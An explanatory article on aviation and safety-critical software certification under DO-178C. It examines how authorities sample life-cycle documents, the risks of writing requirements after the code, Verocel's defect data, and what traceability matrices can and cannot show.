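# Paper-based compliance in software safety certification: late documents, stale specifications, traceability matrices and the evidence on defects

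## What a software certificate attests and what the assessor examines

In software safety certification, a public authority, or an assessor acting for one, accepts that software is fit for a use in which its failure could injure people. Aircraft, trains, cars and medical devices all use such software. The assessor learns about the software mostly from documents: plans, requirements, review records, test results, and the links between them. A standard lists the required documents and the results they must show. Paper-based compliance means meeting such a standard by producing the required documents, whether or not the work they describe shaped the product.

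The standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American non-profit RTCA published in December 2011. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes it as ED-12C. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and programmable systems that perform safety functions, for instance in process plants. ISO 26262 applies to the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, and IEC 62304 sets out the life cycle of medical device software. CMMI (Capability Maturity Model Integration) is a model for grading an organisation's development process from maturity level 1 to 5, after an examination called an appraisal. The grade belongs to the organisation, regardless of what it is building.

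The computer scientist John Rushby explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) that authorities certify a complete aircraft or engine, including its software, rather than the software separately. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Their approval attests only that a particular version of the software, installed in a particular product, satisfied the objectives that apply to it, based on the evidence that the applicant produced and the authority or its delegates chose to look at.

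### From the aircraft rule to the software level

The chain of requirements begins with Section 25.1309 of the American regulations for large aeroplanes, which does not mention software. It sorts failure conditions into five categories, from "catastrophic" to "no effect", and requires worse conditions to be less probable. Catastrophic conditions must be "extremely improbable", which FAA advisory material defines as a probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

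Rushby reproduces a derivation of the 10⁻⁹ figure. It assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ flight hours in total. Each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions each, or 100 conditions in all. If no such event is to be expected in the life of the fleet, the rate for each condition must be no more than about 1 in 10⁷ × 100 hours, which is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Modern fleets are larger and fly more, but the figure is still used.

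Engineers then work downwards, asking what happens if a function such as fuel management is lost, malfunctions or activates without being commanded. They change the design until the consequences are tolerable, for example by adding a backup. Two further industry guidelines, ARP4761 and ARP4754, describe this work; *DO 178C Technical Briefing*, from the testing-tool vendor LDRA, gives ARP4754B as the edition in use. Eventually the engineers reach a component whose internals they no longer analyse for safety. They write requirements for it, assign it a software level based on the worst condition its failure could cause, and from then on check only whether it meets those requirements. For software, DO-178C applies from this point.

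The standard consists mainly of objectives, which are numbered results that a project has to show, such as "low-level requirements comply with high-level requirements". How many apply depends on the software level. Rushby gives the counts for the previous edition, DO-178B, and they differ slightly in the annex tables of DO-178C.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Probability accepted for that effect, per flight hour | Objectives, DO-178B | Objectives, DO-178C |
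|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 65 | 69 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 | 62 |
| D | Minor | no figure | 28 | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | no figure | 0 | 0 |

Levels A and B have almost the same number of objectives. Much of the difference between them is in independence, since someone other than the developer must carry out the check for 30 objectives at Level A and 18 at Level B. Level A also adds the most demanding test criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the outcome. Rushby points out that this objective serves at least three purposes: it makes testing thorough, it exposes code that no test can reach, and it forces the requirements to be about as detailed as the code, because engineers must derive the tests from the requirements while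 measuring coverage on the code. DO-178B did not record these purposes, which makes it hard to judge whether another technique would serve them as well.

Applicants usually use DO-178, but they are not formally required to. The FAA's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C as an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one, though an applicant who chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) has the same provision and adds that an alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety.

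### Requirements and life-cycle data

DO-178C uses two levels of software requirements. Suppose a system requirement calls for a cockpit warning within one minute of smoke appearing in the cargo hold. A high-level requirement specifies what the software must do, such as raise the warning when two of three sensors have read above a threshold for five seconds. A low-level requirement is detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information, so it specifies the sampling rate, the counter and what resets the counter. The code, test cases, test procedures and test results follow. Recorded connections called trace links join each item to the next, and a complete chain from system requirement to test result is called a requirement thread.

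Somebody on the software side chose the two-out-of-three rule and the five seconds, which are not in the system requirement. DO-178C calls requirements that add behaviour in this way derived requirements. Developers must hand them back to the people doing the safety assessment, who may find that five seconds is too long.

The evidence a project produces is called life-cycle data, and DO-178C describes 22 kinds. In *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain* (2015), the NASA researcher C. Michael Holloway sorts them into four groups. Five are plans, for certification, development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. Three are the project's own standards for requirements, design and code. Six are what he calls artifacts: requirements, design description, source code, executable code, trace data and parameter files. The remaining eight are results and reports, including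 test results, problem reports and the final summary. Level D software does not need the three standards or the source code as data items. None of the data has to be in a particular format.

Under DO-178C, each item of data should be unambiguous, complete, verifiable, consistent, modifiable and traceable. Holloway quotes a definition for each quality. Information is consistent, for instance, "if there are no conflicts within it". A reader can check most of these qualities at a desk, but a document can have all six and still describe the wrong behaviour.

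### Correctness and safety

*Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, by NASA Langley researchers Graydon and Holloway, distinguishes correctness from safety. DO-178C is about correctness, and its objectives aim to show that the delivered software meets its requirements. The standard takes those requirements from a safety analysis done elsewhere, excludes all safety analyses from its scope, and does not single out safety-related requirements for special care. A project can therefore satisfy every objective even if a requirement sets a one-minute limit for a fire in the hold and one minute is too long for the kind of fire that starts there.

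The drafters divided the work this way partly so that programmers would not have to be safety experts, and in aviation ARP4754 and ARP4761 cover the rest. ISO 26262 includes its own hazard and risk assessment, though Graydon and Holloway note that even this assessment covers only the failure of individual electrical and electronic items. The standard applies to an electronic stability control system if the manufacturer fits one, but it doesn't cover the decision whether to fit one, which may matter more for safety. Graydon and Holloway also describe software that meets its requirements exactly and still leads maintenance crews into mistakes. In another of their examples, a car radio's speed-sensitive volume control needs a data link to the engine controller, and an attacker might use that link to get at the brakes.

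The standard derives its software levels from tolerable rates of failure, yet none of its objectives measures a rate. A Level A project collects more evidence of correctness than a Level C project, and Rushby calls it a conundrum how the extra evidence gives assurance of rarer failure. Graydon and Holloway observe that no objective measures correctness directly either. Each concerns something an assessor can check, such as whether someone reviewed the requirements or whether the tests reached a specified coverage. An assessor who finds every objective satisfied has learned that people did this work, or at least that records of it exist.

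### What reaches the authority, and the four audits

The applicant routinely sends the authority very little of the life-cycle data. It submits the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification at the start, and at the end a Software Accomplishment Summary and a Software Configuration Index, which identifies the exact version of the software. Under the FAA circular, the applicant keeps the rest and must make it available on request. If the FAA decides to take no part in a project, the circular allows the applicant to consider the objectives for liaison with the authority satisfied once the required data exist.

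The authority may hold reviews between the plan and the summary. There are customarily four, called stages of involvement. The fullest public timetable for them is in EASA's *Software Aspects of Certification* (2011), a superseded draft.

The planning review (SOI 1) takes place when most of the plans and standards are complete. The reviewer reads them to decide whether a project that followed them would satisfy the objectives. The development review (SOI 2) takes place when at least 75% of the requirements, design and code exist and have been through the applicant's own reviews. The reviewer traces individual system requirements down to the code and looks at the records of the applicant's reviews. The verification review (SOI 3) takes place when test and other verification data meet the same 75% threshold, and the reviewer reads the test cases, procedures, results and coverage analyses. The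 final review (SOI 4) follows the last software build. The reviewer examines the summary, the configuration index and the problems still open, and checks whether the applicant has closed the actions from earlier reviews.

EASA distinguished two kinds of result, findings and observations. A finding is a failure to show compliance with an objective, and by default the applicant must resolve it before approval. An observation is a possible improvement to the process, which the applicant does not have to make.

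Both authorities have since taken most of this detail out of their public guidance. EASA's *Software Aspects of Certification* (2013), a proposed revision, moved the agency's review procedure into an internal handbook available on request. In April 2017, the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) dropped part of its chapter on reviews "to allow flexibility in conducting software reviews". The FAA order now in force, *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), does not name the four stages and refers to the number of software reviews, "if any".

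Europe retains the stages as planning, development, verification and final audits. The number carried out depends on a risk class, which EASA (2024) sets out in its memorandum on the agency's level of involvement. The class combines the software level with the likelihood that the applicant has failed to comply somewhere. The British counterpart of the underlying guidance, *AMC 21.B.100(a) and 21.A.15(b)(6)* from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), describes this likelihood as a prediction based on the design's novelty and complexity and the design organisation's past performance.

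| Risk class | On-site audits by EASA | Desk audits by EASA | What EASA reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | Nothing |
| 2 | None | Planning and final | Plans, final summary, configuration index |
| 3 | One | Planning and final | The same, and the applicant's own review reports on request |
| 4 | As necessary, typically two | Planning and final | The same, and the applicant's own review reports on request |

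Level A software falls into class 1, 2, 3 or 4 as the likelihood rises from very low to high. So when an experienced company makes a modest change to a familiar flight-control program, EASA may neither audit the software nor review its documents, even though a failure of that program could destroy the aircraft. EASA keeps the right to look at any compliance data, whatever the class. Level D software never rises above class 2, so EASA foresees no on-site audit for it.

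The FAA order uses a points system to similar effect. Its optional example worksheets score a project on criteria such as the developer's certification experience, the complexity of the system and the record of software problems in service. The maximum score is 212. A Level A project needs only medium FAA involvement if it scores above 130, and high involvement if it scores lower. A good result in a capability assessment, such as one using the Capability Maturity Model (CMMI's predecessor), adds at most 4 points.

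### Who does the reading

The person reviewing the documents at an audit is often not a government employee. The FAA order lets the agency delegate any number of on-site and desk reviews to authorised designees. The best known are Designated Engineering Representatives, engineers who work for the companies concerned but have FAA approval. According to Rushby, they perform much of the oversight, stay with a project throughout, and conduct the stage-of-involvement reviews. In Europe, a company with a design organisation approval has its own certification staff. In 2011 EASA allowed reviews to be delegated to these staff, and it expected the applicant to run an equivalent review process in any case. At that time it usually asked for the reports of those internal reviews. Under the 2024 table, applicants provide the reports on request in the two higher risk classes, and EASA does not ask for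 them in the two lower ones.

Rushby mentions the objection that designees are checking their own company's work, and gives two answers. An engineer inside the company knows the system better than a visitor can, and DO-178 requires more checking than the FAA could staff alone. These are good reasons to delegate, but they don't remove the conflict of interest, which the authority has to deal with by supervising its designees. Monitoring designees is one of the four purposes that the FAA order gives for software reviews. But the example worksheets also award up to 55 of their 212 points for the designees' experience, independence and effectiveness, and a high total means less FAA involvement. Giving less scrutiny to designees who score well is a reasonable way to use scarce staff, as long as the scores are right.

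### What a sample can miss

A large project has thousands of requirements, so the assessor cannot read everything. The FAA order calls sampling "the primary means of assessing the compliance of the software processes and data". Its first example is following the trace from system requirements through design and code to test results.

A small sample can easily miss errors. Suppose a project has 1,000 requirement threads and 5% of them are wrong, for example because a test does not exercise its requirement or the code does something else. An auditor picks 20 at random. Each pick has a 0.95 chance of being sound, so the chance of finding no errors is about 0.95²⁰, or 36%, even though 50 threads are wrong. The auditor would have to sample 59 threads to bring that chance below 5%. If only 1% of the threads are wrong, a sample of 20 will contain no errors 82% of the time.

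These figures overstate how well the audit detects errors, because they assume that the auditor recognises every wrong thread. At the original 5% error rate, an auditor who recognises only half of them will find no errors 60% of the time. But a project that neglected the work will not get through. If 30% of threads are wrong, the chance of a clean sample of 20 is less than one in a thousand. Sampling is poor at catching isolated errors but good at catching a development process that has broken down, which is a fair part of what the authorities want, since the audit is there to judge the process.

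Auditors can improve their chances of finding errors by picking threads where they expect trouble. The published guidance uses risk to decide how closely to examine a project and leaves the choice of threads to the reviewer, but the same risk factors apply to threads: functions whose failure would be worst, new or complex features, parts from an inexperienced supplier, and requirements that changed late. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 threads have these risk factors and contain 40 of the 50 errors. One in five of these threads is then wrong, so the probability that 20 random picks from this group miss every error is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, compared with 36% for 20 random picks from all 1,000.

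Such a sample no longer represents the project. The FAA defines sampling as selecting a representative set from which the reviewer judges all the data, but nobody can estimate the overall error rate from threads chosen because they looked suspicious. Picking by risk also depends on the auditor's guess about where the errors are, and it does worse than picking at random if they are in old, routine code that everyone trusts. A sensible auditor would choose some threads by risk and others at random.

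### Three histories behind the same documents

A DO-178C project produces the same kinds of data whatever order people worked in, and the sampling calculation does not depend on how a thread was produced. That history still matters a good deal to the documents' value, so three cases need separate names.

In the first case, engineers write the documents before the code and have already used them by the time an auditor reads them. They argue over the requirements, programmers code from them, and testers who have not seen the code write tests from them. When the code turns out to need something else, somebody changes the requirement.

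Other late documents are written with real analysis. The code already exists, perhaps from an earlier product or a prototype, and engineers derive the missing requirements from it, which is called reverse engineering in certification. At each point they ask what the code ought to do, compare the answer with the system requirements, and raise a problem report where the two differ. The documents come too late to help engineers write the first version of the program, but the analysis can still find faults in it, which may improve the version that flies.

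Documents written only to show an assessor are also written after the code, but their writers don't ask what the code should do. Someone paraphrases a function as a low-level requirement, writes a test that confirms the paraphrase, and enters the trace links. If the function is wrong, the requirement is wrong in the same way, and the test still passes.

A single thread, read on its own, may look the same in all three cases, but the surrounding evidence can differ. Configuration records carry dates. Real analysis, early or late, tends to produce problem reports and corrections, although having few of them can also mean that the code was good. An engineer who has worked with a requirement can usually explain why it has the value it has. An auditor on site can ask for that explanation, and the FAA order lists access to the software staff among the advantages of an on-site visit. In EASA's risk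 class 2, the reviewer works at a desk and receives the plans, the final summary and the configuration index, which look much alike however the project was carried out.

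## Writing the requirements after the code

Companies often want to fly existing software that lacks most of the documents DO-178C asks for. The code may come from an earlier project with thinner records, or from a supplier who never expected it to go into an aircraft. *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems* (Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels, 2016), a research report for the FAA, gives the example of open-source compilers. Anyone can download the source code of the libraries that such a compiler adds to a program, but it comes without requirements. A project that uses the libraries in flight software has to write the requirements from the code. DO-178C allows this, though its wording on the point is inconsistent.

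### Two sections that disagree

DO-178B, published in 1992, lets each applicant decide the order of work. Section 3 describes separate processes for requirements, design, coding and verification, which the applicant arranges into a life cycle. Section 12.1.4, on bringing older software up to the standard, explicitly allows applicants to use reverse engineering to regenerate inadequate or missing life-cycle data (item d).

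Section 5.2.1a reads differently: "The software architecture and low-level requirements are developed from the high-level requirements." A team that derives its low-level requirements from source code cannot satisfy that sentence as written, and Romanski and colleagues call the two sections inconsistent. The annex tables, which summarise the objectives, are less strict. They list only "Low-level requirements are developed", without naming a source. Most of the verification objectives don't depend on the order either. For example, a reviewer can check whether a low-level requirement complies with a high-level one regardless of which was written first.

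The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists both sections under the same numbers in DO-178C, but DO-178C defines reverse engineering more broadly. DO-178B defined it as extracting design information from source code, while DO-178C defines it as developing higher-level software data from any existing software data, which includes writing high-level requirements from low-level ones. The new definition does not explain how a team that starts from code can meet an objective that starts from requirements. Romanski and colleagues based their analysis on DO-178B. They expected it to hold for DO-178C but left that evaluation to others.

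Their definition depends on where a document's information came from, so a late date alone does not make a document reverse-engineered. If engineers write the low-level requirements after the code but without seeing it, that is not reverse engineering, and the requirements can serve as an independent check on the code. If nobody kept the version records that would show the source, Romanski and colleagues advise assuming that some information flowed from the code back into the requirements.

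### The authorities' worries

By 2003 several applicants had proposed the method, each in a different form, and the authorities were judging the proposals case by case. That June the Certification Authorities Software Team, a group of the authorities' software specialists, set out its concerns in a position paper, CAST-18.

Romanski and colleagues go through these concerns one at a time. Some are about disclosure. A company's plans may describe a conventional process that starts with requirements while its staff start with the code, and the authority finds out after most of the work is finished. Other concerns are about the code itself. It may still be changing and have no acceptable service history, and its original developers may not have followed any comparable standard. If they have left, there may be nobody who can explain whether a value in the code was a design decision or an accident.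 CAST-18 also warned that the software might lack safety functions that the aircraft needs. An engineer who works only from the code would struggle to notice a missing function, because there is no code for it.

Another concern was that the requirements might be too close to the code, repeating its details at every level. Rierson and Lingberg (2003) made a similar objection in *Reverse engineering of software life cycle data in certification projects*. They accepted reverse engineering as a way to make sure that the data is correct, that people understand the software and that it functions as the system requires, but rejected some developers' proposal to generate the data "without intent to build in quality".

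Romanski and colleagues usually reply to CAST-18 that conventional development runs the same risks. Programmers who start from requirements also leave interfaces undescribed and add behaviour without telling the safety engineers, and reviews should catch this in either case. That reply is mostly fair, but they are less convincing on CAST-18's complaint that nobody had justified the method. They answer that 63 of the 162 people in their survey had worked on projects that used it, and that only one project had failed to get approval. However, the authorities were worried about accepting documents with too little behind them, and the number of approvals cannot show whether that worry was justified.

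Some of the risks are clearly worse when engineers write the requirements after the code. In one of the report's examples, a system requirement says that reverse thrust shall be inhibited if there is no weight on the wheels. The high-level requirement beneath it says that a signal called REVERSE THRUST shall be TRUE when bit 7 at a given memory address is zero. A programmer writing code from these requirements would have to ask whether TRUE means "inhibited", whether zero means that the wheels are carrying weight, and how quickly the bit follows the real state of the wheels. An engineer writing the requirements from existing code can find an answer to each question in the code. Because the software appears to work, it is tempting to write those answers down without asking whether they are right.

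Leftover debugging code is another example. Programmers often add instructions to record internal values while they look for a fault, and sometimes forget to remove them. Normally such code has no requirement, so a reviewer can spot it as dead code and have it removed. But if an engineer writes a requirement for every fragment of the program, the leftover code gets a requirement and then a test, and it no longer looks like dead code.

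### "Faking" a rational process

Long before CAST-18, the computer scientists Parnas and Clements (1986) gave the best-known defence of documents that don't follow the actual order of work. In *A Rational Design Process*, they argued that no project will ever derive its software step by step from a statement of requirements, but that its documents should still look as if it had. They called this faking a rational design process.

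Parnas and Clements gave seven reasons why the real process never follows the ideal order. For example, customers don't know exactly what they want, and many of the relevant facts only emerge during coding. Requirements also change for outside reasons, and managers press teams to reuse software written for another purpose. Parnas and Clements still wanted designers to follow the ideal order as closely as possible, because looking for the facts early reduces backtracking later. When designers do have to backtrack, they should correct every document the change affects, so that the final set describes the current design and helps maintainers understand the program. Mathematicians similarly publish a polished proof instead of the tortuous one they found first, because readers want to know whether the theorem is true.

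Parnas and Clements opposed leaving the documents until the end. They wanted people to design by writing them, so that no decision counts until it is written down. Where information is missing, the writer marks the gap. The documents also record which alternatives the designers rejected and why, which nobody can recover from the finished code. They were scathing about documentation that programmers write as an afterthought "because some bureaucrat requires it", and predicted that a document nobody has used before its publication will always be poor. They also observed that people who write the documents after years with a system take its major decisions for granted and record the small details they are afraid of forgetting. An outside engineer who works from the code may never have known the major decisions.

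The essay supports requirements that a team used during development and tidied up afterwards. It partly supports late documents based on real analysis, since a maintainer can use an accurate description whenever it was written, but it doesn't support paraphrases of the code. Its evidence is one case, a 1978 requirements document for the A-7E aircraft from Parnas and Clements's own demonstration project. The organisation testing the software still used the document to choose tests years later. That is a good sign for carefully written requirements, but Parnas and Clements did not count errors or compare the project with another.

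In certification, an assessor reads the documents partly as evidence of how people did the work, so a tidied-up history that would help a maintainer can mislead an assessor. Romanski and colleagues therefore want applicants to describe any reverse engineering openly in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification. An applicant who leaves it out risks trouble when the auditors discover the reverse engineering.

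### The procedure in the FAA report

The FAA commissioned the research in 2009. Verocel (2009), a company that produces certification evidence for other firms' software, announced the contract and named its president, George Romanski, as one of the two investigators. The other was Mike DeWalt, chief scientist of the consultancy Certification Services. Dewi Daniels, of Verocel's British company, carried out the second phase. The FAA's review team included at least one sceptic, Barbara Lingberg, who co-wrote the critical paper of 2003.

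The team first freezes the code by putting it under configuration management. Everyone then works from one identified version and can retrieve an exact copy of it, and later changes go through a problem report. Engineers next check the code against a coding standard, which the team has to write before starting on the requirements if the original programmers had none. Engineers can do this first review without requirements because it covers only the code's form and internal consistency. If the code is unstable, the team should return to ordinary debugging, since every change to the code would force them to redo the requirements.

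Next, an engineer derives the low-level requirements from the frozen code and from anything else that might reveal its purpose, such as old specifications and user manuals. The engineer should also look for faults while doing this. For example, if a function receives a pointer (the address of a value stored elsewhere in memory), a complete requirement would have the function check that the address is valid before using it. If the code lacks that check, the engineer should report the problem immediately rather than leave it for the code reviewer. Any such checks that the code does contain must appear as requirements so that testers will exercise them.

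Reviewers then check the low-level requirements for consistency and conformity with the project's standards before comparing them with the code. In conventional development, a mismatch normally means that the code is wrong, because the programmer was supposed to follow the requirement. When the requirements are written after the code, either may be wrong. Once the two agree, the team derives high-level requirements from the low-level ones, reviews them in the same way, and records trace links from them to the system requirements.

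This work can show only that each layer accurately represents the one below it, including any errors. The last step is therefore to have a subject matter expert check the high-level requirements against their knowledge of how the system should behave. In conventional development, this knowledge is used at the start, to write the requirements. A complex system usually needs several experts, because hardly anyone knows both the aircraft system and the details of the code.

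Experts' knowledge can also have gaps. The report describes a door that opens when the software sends one pulse to the latch and another to the door. A new, lighter latch closes again before the door can move, so the programmer adds a delay to hold the latch open longer. The door then works, but nobody tells the expert about the change, and the longer current heats the wire to the latch and creates a fire hazard. Someone deriving requirements from this program would find the delay and could describe it accurately, but the description would help only if it reached a safety engineer who thought about the wire. The report therefore recommends that engineers flag any such addition as a derived requirement and pass it to the safety assessment.

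Some information isn't in the code. Verocel's engineers found this with an Ada runtime library, the supporting code that programs in the language Ada need to run. They could deduce most of what the library's elementary mathematical functions were meant to do from the software and the available documents, but not how precise the answers had to be. An engineer can measure how accurate the code's answers are, but whether that accuracy is enough depends on what the aircraft does with the answers.

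The report rules out low-level requirements that merely restate the code, for instance in pseudocode. But if a requirement is too far from the layer beneath it, reviewers can't follow how one leads to the other. Romanski and colleagues ask for a balance but don't say how to measure it, so reviewers have to use judgement.

To validate the procedure, the researchers compared it with two projects that Verocel had already finished. The software project was the Ada library, which the FAA had accepted for use on the Boeing 787 at levels up to A. They found Verocel's practice broadly consistent with the procedure, with some gaps. The company's standard plans did not mention subject matter experts, although staff of the library's developer had reviewed the requirements. Its review checklist did not include a check for requirements that were too close to the code. A company that compares its past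 work with its own proposal can show that the procedure is workable, but not that it works better than another. The library was also a favourable case, because its high-level requirements came largely from the published Ada reference manual, which describes the intended behaviour independently of this particular code.

### A warning that comes one knot late

An example shows why copying matters. Suppose an aircraft has a speed limit of 340 knots, and its software receives the airspeed in whole knots. The designers wanted a warning at or above the limit, but the programmer wrote a test for "speed > limit", so the warning stays off at exactly 340 knots.

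An engineer who copies the code writes the low-level requirement "The software shall activate the warning when speed is greater than the limit." An engineer who finds out what the function is for writes "at or above the limit" instead. Testers then try the limit itself and a value on each side of it.

| Airspeed | What the code does | Result expected from the copied requirement | Result expected from the intended requirement |
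|---|---|---|---|
| 339 knots | No warning | No warning | No warning |
| 340 knots | No warning | No warning | Warning |
| 341 knots | Warning | Warning | Warning |

With the copied requirement, all three tests pass. They achieve full MC/DC, since the decision has only one condition and the tests make it both true and false. The trace links from requirement to code to test are complete. With the other requirement, the test at 340 knots fails and somebody has to investigate.

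The second engineer must have got "at or above" from a system requirement, a manual or a person, because it isn't in the code. If the system requirement is only that the software shall warn of excessive speed, the engineer should ask an expert. The expert may say the code is right, but either answer settles a question that the first engineer never raised.

This mistake can also happen in conventional development. If the person who wrote the requirement put "above" where the designers meant "at or above", the programmer and the tester would both follow it, and the tests would pass. But if the requirement was right and the programmer made the slip, the test would catch it. A requirement copied from the code would repeat the slip, so tests based on it can't find even simple coding errors. They can still detect later changes to the program's behaviour, which is useful to maintainers. Romanski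 and colleagues note in their recommendations that tests of this kind exercise the implementation and not the expected behaviour. Tools that paraphrase code automatically have the same limitation unless somebody specifies what the code is meant to do.

### How common the method is

In July 2010 the researchers sent a questionnaire to online groups and mailing lists with 3,995 entries, many of them for the same people. They received 162 responses about software from people with long experience, about 30% of whom were certifiers (authority staff or designees). People who had used the method were presumably more likely to reply, and 380 of the entries were on an internal Verocel list. The results are therefore better evidence that the practice was well established than of how common it was.

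Of the 162 respondents, 63 (about 40%) had worked on at least one project that used reverse engineering, although the report's conclusion describes them as a majority. A separate question about projects put forward for approval, which 65 engineers answered, gave a higher figure of 68%. Developers also used the method on critical software. When asked to pick one such project, 17 of 42 chose a Level A project and 14 a Level B one.

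Among engineers who had used the method, 83% described working in rounds, writing code from draft requirements and then refining both. Many of these projects therefore did not begin with a finished program from elsewhere. Between 67% and 80% of the engineers had used the method to fill gaps in the documents of current or earlier projects. These practices are close to the untidy process that Parnas and Clements thought unavoidable. About 60% of the engineers had also derived at least some high-level requirements from source code. That surprised the researchers, who consider it difficult and expensive to work out a program's outward behaviour from its internals.

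The certifiers disagreed about reverse engineering. Eighteen per cent said that they reject any project that uses it, while 53% had granted approval based on the DO-178B objectives alone. There were only about 49 certifiers, so the 18% represents at most about nine people. Developers reported that authorities had initially rejected fewer than 5% of their projects. Romanski and colleagues assume that applicants overcame these rejections by supplying more documents. Another possible explanation for the low rate is that companies avoid proposing the method to certifiers known to dislike it. In 38% of the developers' projects, the certifier had asked for something beyond the text of DO-178B.

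Only about 60% of the developers said they had access to domain experts during the work. The report calls these experts critical to any such project because they make the final judgement about the behaviour. A project without one may still have had good system requirements to compare with the code. If it had neither, its engineers could confirm what the program did but had little basis for deciding whether that behaviour was wanted.

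The survey also asked whether projects with reverse engineering have more problems than others. Of 47 engineers, 27 said about the same, 13 said more and 7 said fewer. The researchers admit the question was unclear, because "problems" could mean faults in the software or difficulties with the method.

Companies still write requirements after the code under DO-178C, partly because of cost. *Adapting DO-178C Processes by Implementing a Reverse Engineering Technique* (2014), from the Turkish research institute TUBITAK BILGEM, describes how the institute's engineers produced requirements, design and test cases for two existing third-party libraries, and reports a certification process 2.6 times faster. That speed is a good reason for a company to choose the method, but it doesn't show that the requirements are good, because carelessly paraphrasing the code would be even faster.

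### Verocel's problem reports

The best evidence that late documents can improve software comes from Verocel's records. The company analysed the problem reports its engineers had filed on 13 finished projects, leaving out near-duplicate projects for the same customer. Together the projects contained about 250,000 lines of code, excluding blank lines and comments, an average of about 19,000 lines each. (The body of the report gives an average of 357,000 lines per project, which is more than the total.) About 61% of the code was Level A and 38% was Level B.

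Verocel grades problems from 1 to 4, with 1 the most serious. The analysis covers the 2,064 reports in grades 1 and 2, roughly half of all the reports. Grade 1 problems must be fixed, and grade 2 problems should be fixed unless someone can justify leaving them. The report's example of a grade 2 problem that could be left is a square root function that gives a wrong answer for negative numbers, in a program that never passes it one.

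| How engineers found the problem | All serious reports | Errors in the code only |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis, mostly while deriving requirements and design | 1,108 (54%) | 849 (58%) |
| Chance observation while working on something else | 168 (8%) | 108 (7%) |
| Formal review | 315 (15%) | 150 (10%) |
| Functional and beta tests | 364 (18%) | 303 (21%) |
| Coverage analysis | 87 (4%) | 38 (3%) |
| System test | 22 (1%) | 16 (1%) |
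| Total | 2,064 | 1,464 |

Tests of all kinds, including coverage analysis, account for 23% of the reports, less than half the share found while engineers were deriving the documents. The two shares are not a fair comparison of the methods, because Verocel writes its tests after the low-level requirements, so testers could find only the errors that the engineers deriving those requirements had missed. Verocel also does little system testing itself.

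The number of errors matters more than the percentages. The code's developers had finished, run and debugged it before Verocel received it. Verocel's staff then found 1,464 serious errors, nearly six per thousand lines, and found more than half of them while working out what the code was supposed to do. Even if many were as harmless as the square root error, that is a substantial number for software mostly at Levels A and B. Engineers who analyze code while documenting it late can clearly find real faults before the software flies. The records don't show how much writing the requirements helped. The same engineers might have found as many errors by reading the code just as closely and writing nothing down, although having to state what each function is for is a good way to make someone read closely.

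The report also says that nobody reported any errors in the delivered software, apart from a few minor ones that Verocel had judged inconsequential and documented at delivery. It compares this with averages that the software-measurement specialist Capers Jones published in 1997. For military software developed in the conventional order, Jones gives 7.89 remaining defects per thousand lines in the first year of use. Romanski and colleagues assume that 13% of these are serious, or about one per thousand lines. At that rate, 250,000 lines would contain around 260 serious defects, but none were reported in the delivered software.

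The comparison is much weaker than it looks from those numbers. Of Jones's 7.89 remaining defects, 2.93 are in requirements, 1.82 in documentation and only 0.70 in coding. On the same 13% assumption, the coding defects alone would come to about 23 in a quarter of a million lines. The 13% comes from Jones's breakdown for a typical C program of about 12,500 lines. About half of all problems were serious on Verocel's scale, so the two scales evidently measure different things.

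There is no control group either. Verocel's projects, mostly Level A and B software, all went through the full set of reviews and tests and obtained approval. A low number of later errors might be due to that scrutiny, or to code that was sound from the start, rather than to the order in which people wrote the documents. The report also doesn't say how long the delivered software had been in use or how users would have reported faults to Verocel. Verocel sells this service, supplied the data and decided which later errors were inconsequential.

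A fairer test would give the same debugged programs to two groups of engineers for the same number of hours. One group would derive requirements and then test against them, while the other would review the code and test it against whatever specification already existed. Romanski and colleagues found very little published research on reverse engineering for safety-critical software, and they cite no experiment of this kind.

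## What a traceability matrix shows and what it cannot

The trace links in the airspeed example were complete, and the warning still came one knot late. A project records such links in a traceability matrix, a table meant to show that the code implements every requirement, that each requirement has a test, and that all the code has a purpose. NASA's *Software Engineering Handbook* describes the matrix as objective evidence of compliance, and also lists uses for engineers. For instance, a tester can follow the links upwards from a failed test to see whether an unclear requirement caused the failure.

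### A relation between sets

Let R be the set of requirements, C the set of pieces of code (functions, say) and T the set of tests. The matrix holds two relations, I and V. I is a set of pairs (r, c), each recording somebody's judgement that code c implements requirement r. V is a set of pairs (r, t), each recording that test t verifies requirement r. V can be drawn as a table with a row for each requirement, a column for each test, and a mark for each pair in the set. Nearly all the cells are empty. A project with 1,000 requirements and 3,000 tests has three million cells and perhaps a few thousand marks.

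Software can compute several things from these sets without knowing what any requirement means:

- requirements with no test: every r for which V contains no pair (r, t)
- requirements with no code: every r for which I contains no pair (r, c)
- code with no requirement: every c for which I contains no pair (r, c)
- tests with no requirement: every t for which V contains no pair (r, t)
- broken links: pairs in which one of the two items no longer exists
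- requirements coverage: the number of requirements with at least one test, divided by the number of requirements

If 388 of 400 requirements have a test, requirements coverage is 97%. MC/DC and similar measures instead concern how much of the code the tests execute. Software can also follow a chain of links, so if a system requirement is linked to a high-level requirement that is linked to a test, the software can trace the system requirement to that test.

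Rempel's doctoral thesis, *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (2016), compares a project's links with a plan that lists the kinds of link it needs, such as a link from every hazard to a requirement. The comparison distinguishes a project that never set up hazard links from one that set them up but left out three hazards. It also identifies kinds of link that nobody planned, which take effort to maintain and may serve no purpose. But Rempel's formal rule counts an item as linked once it has one link of the required kind, so a requirement that needs three tests passes the check when it is linked to only one.

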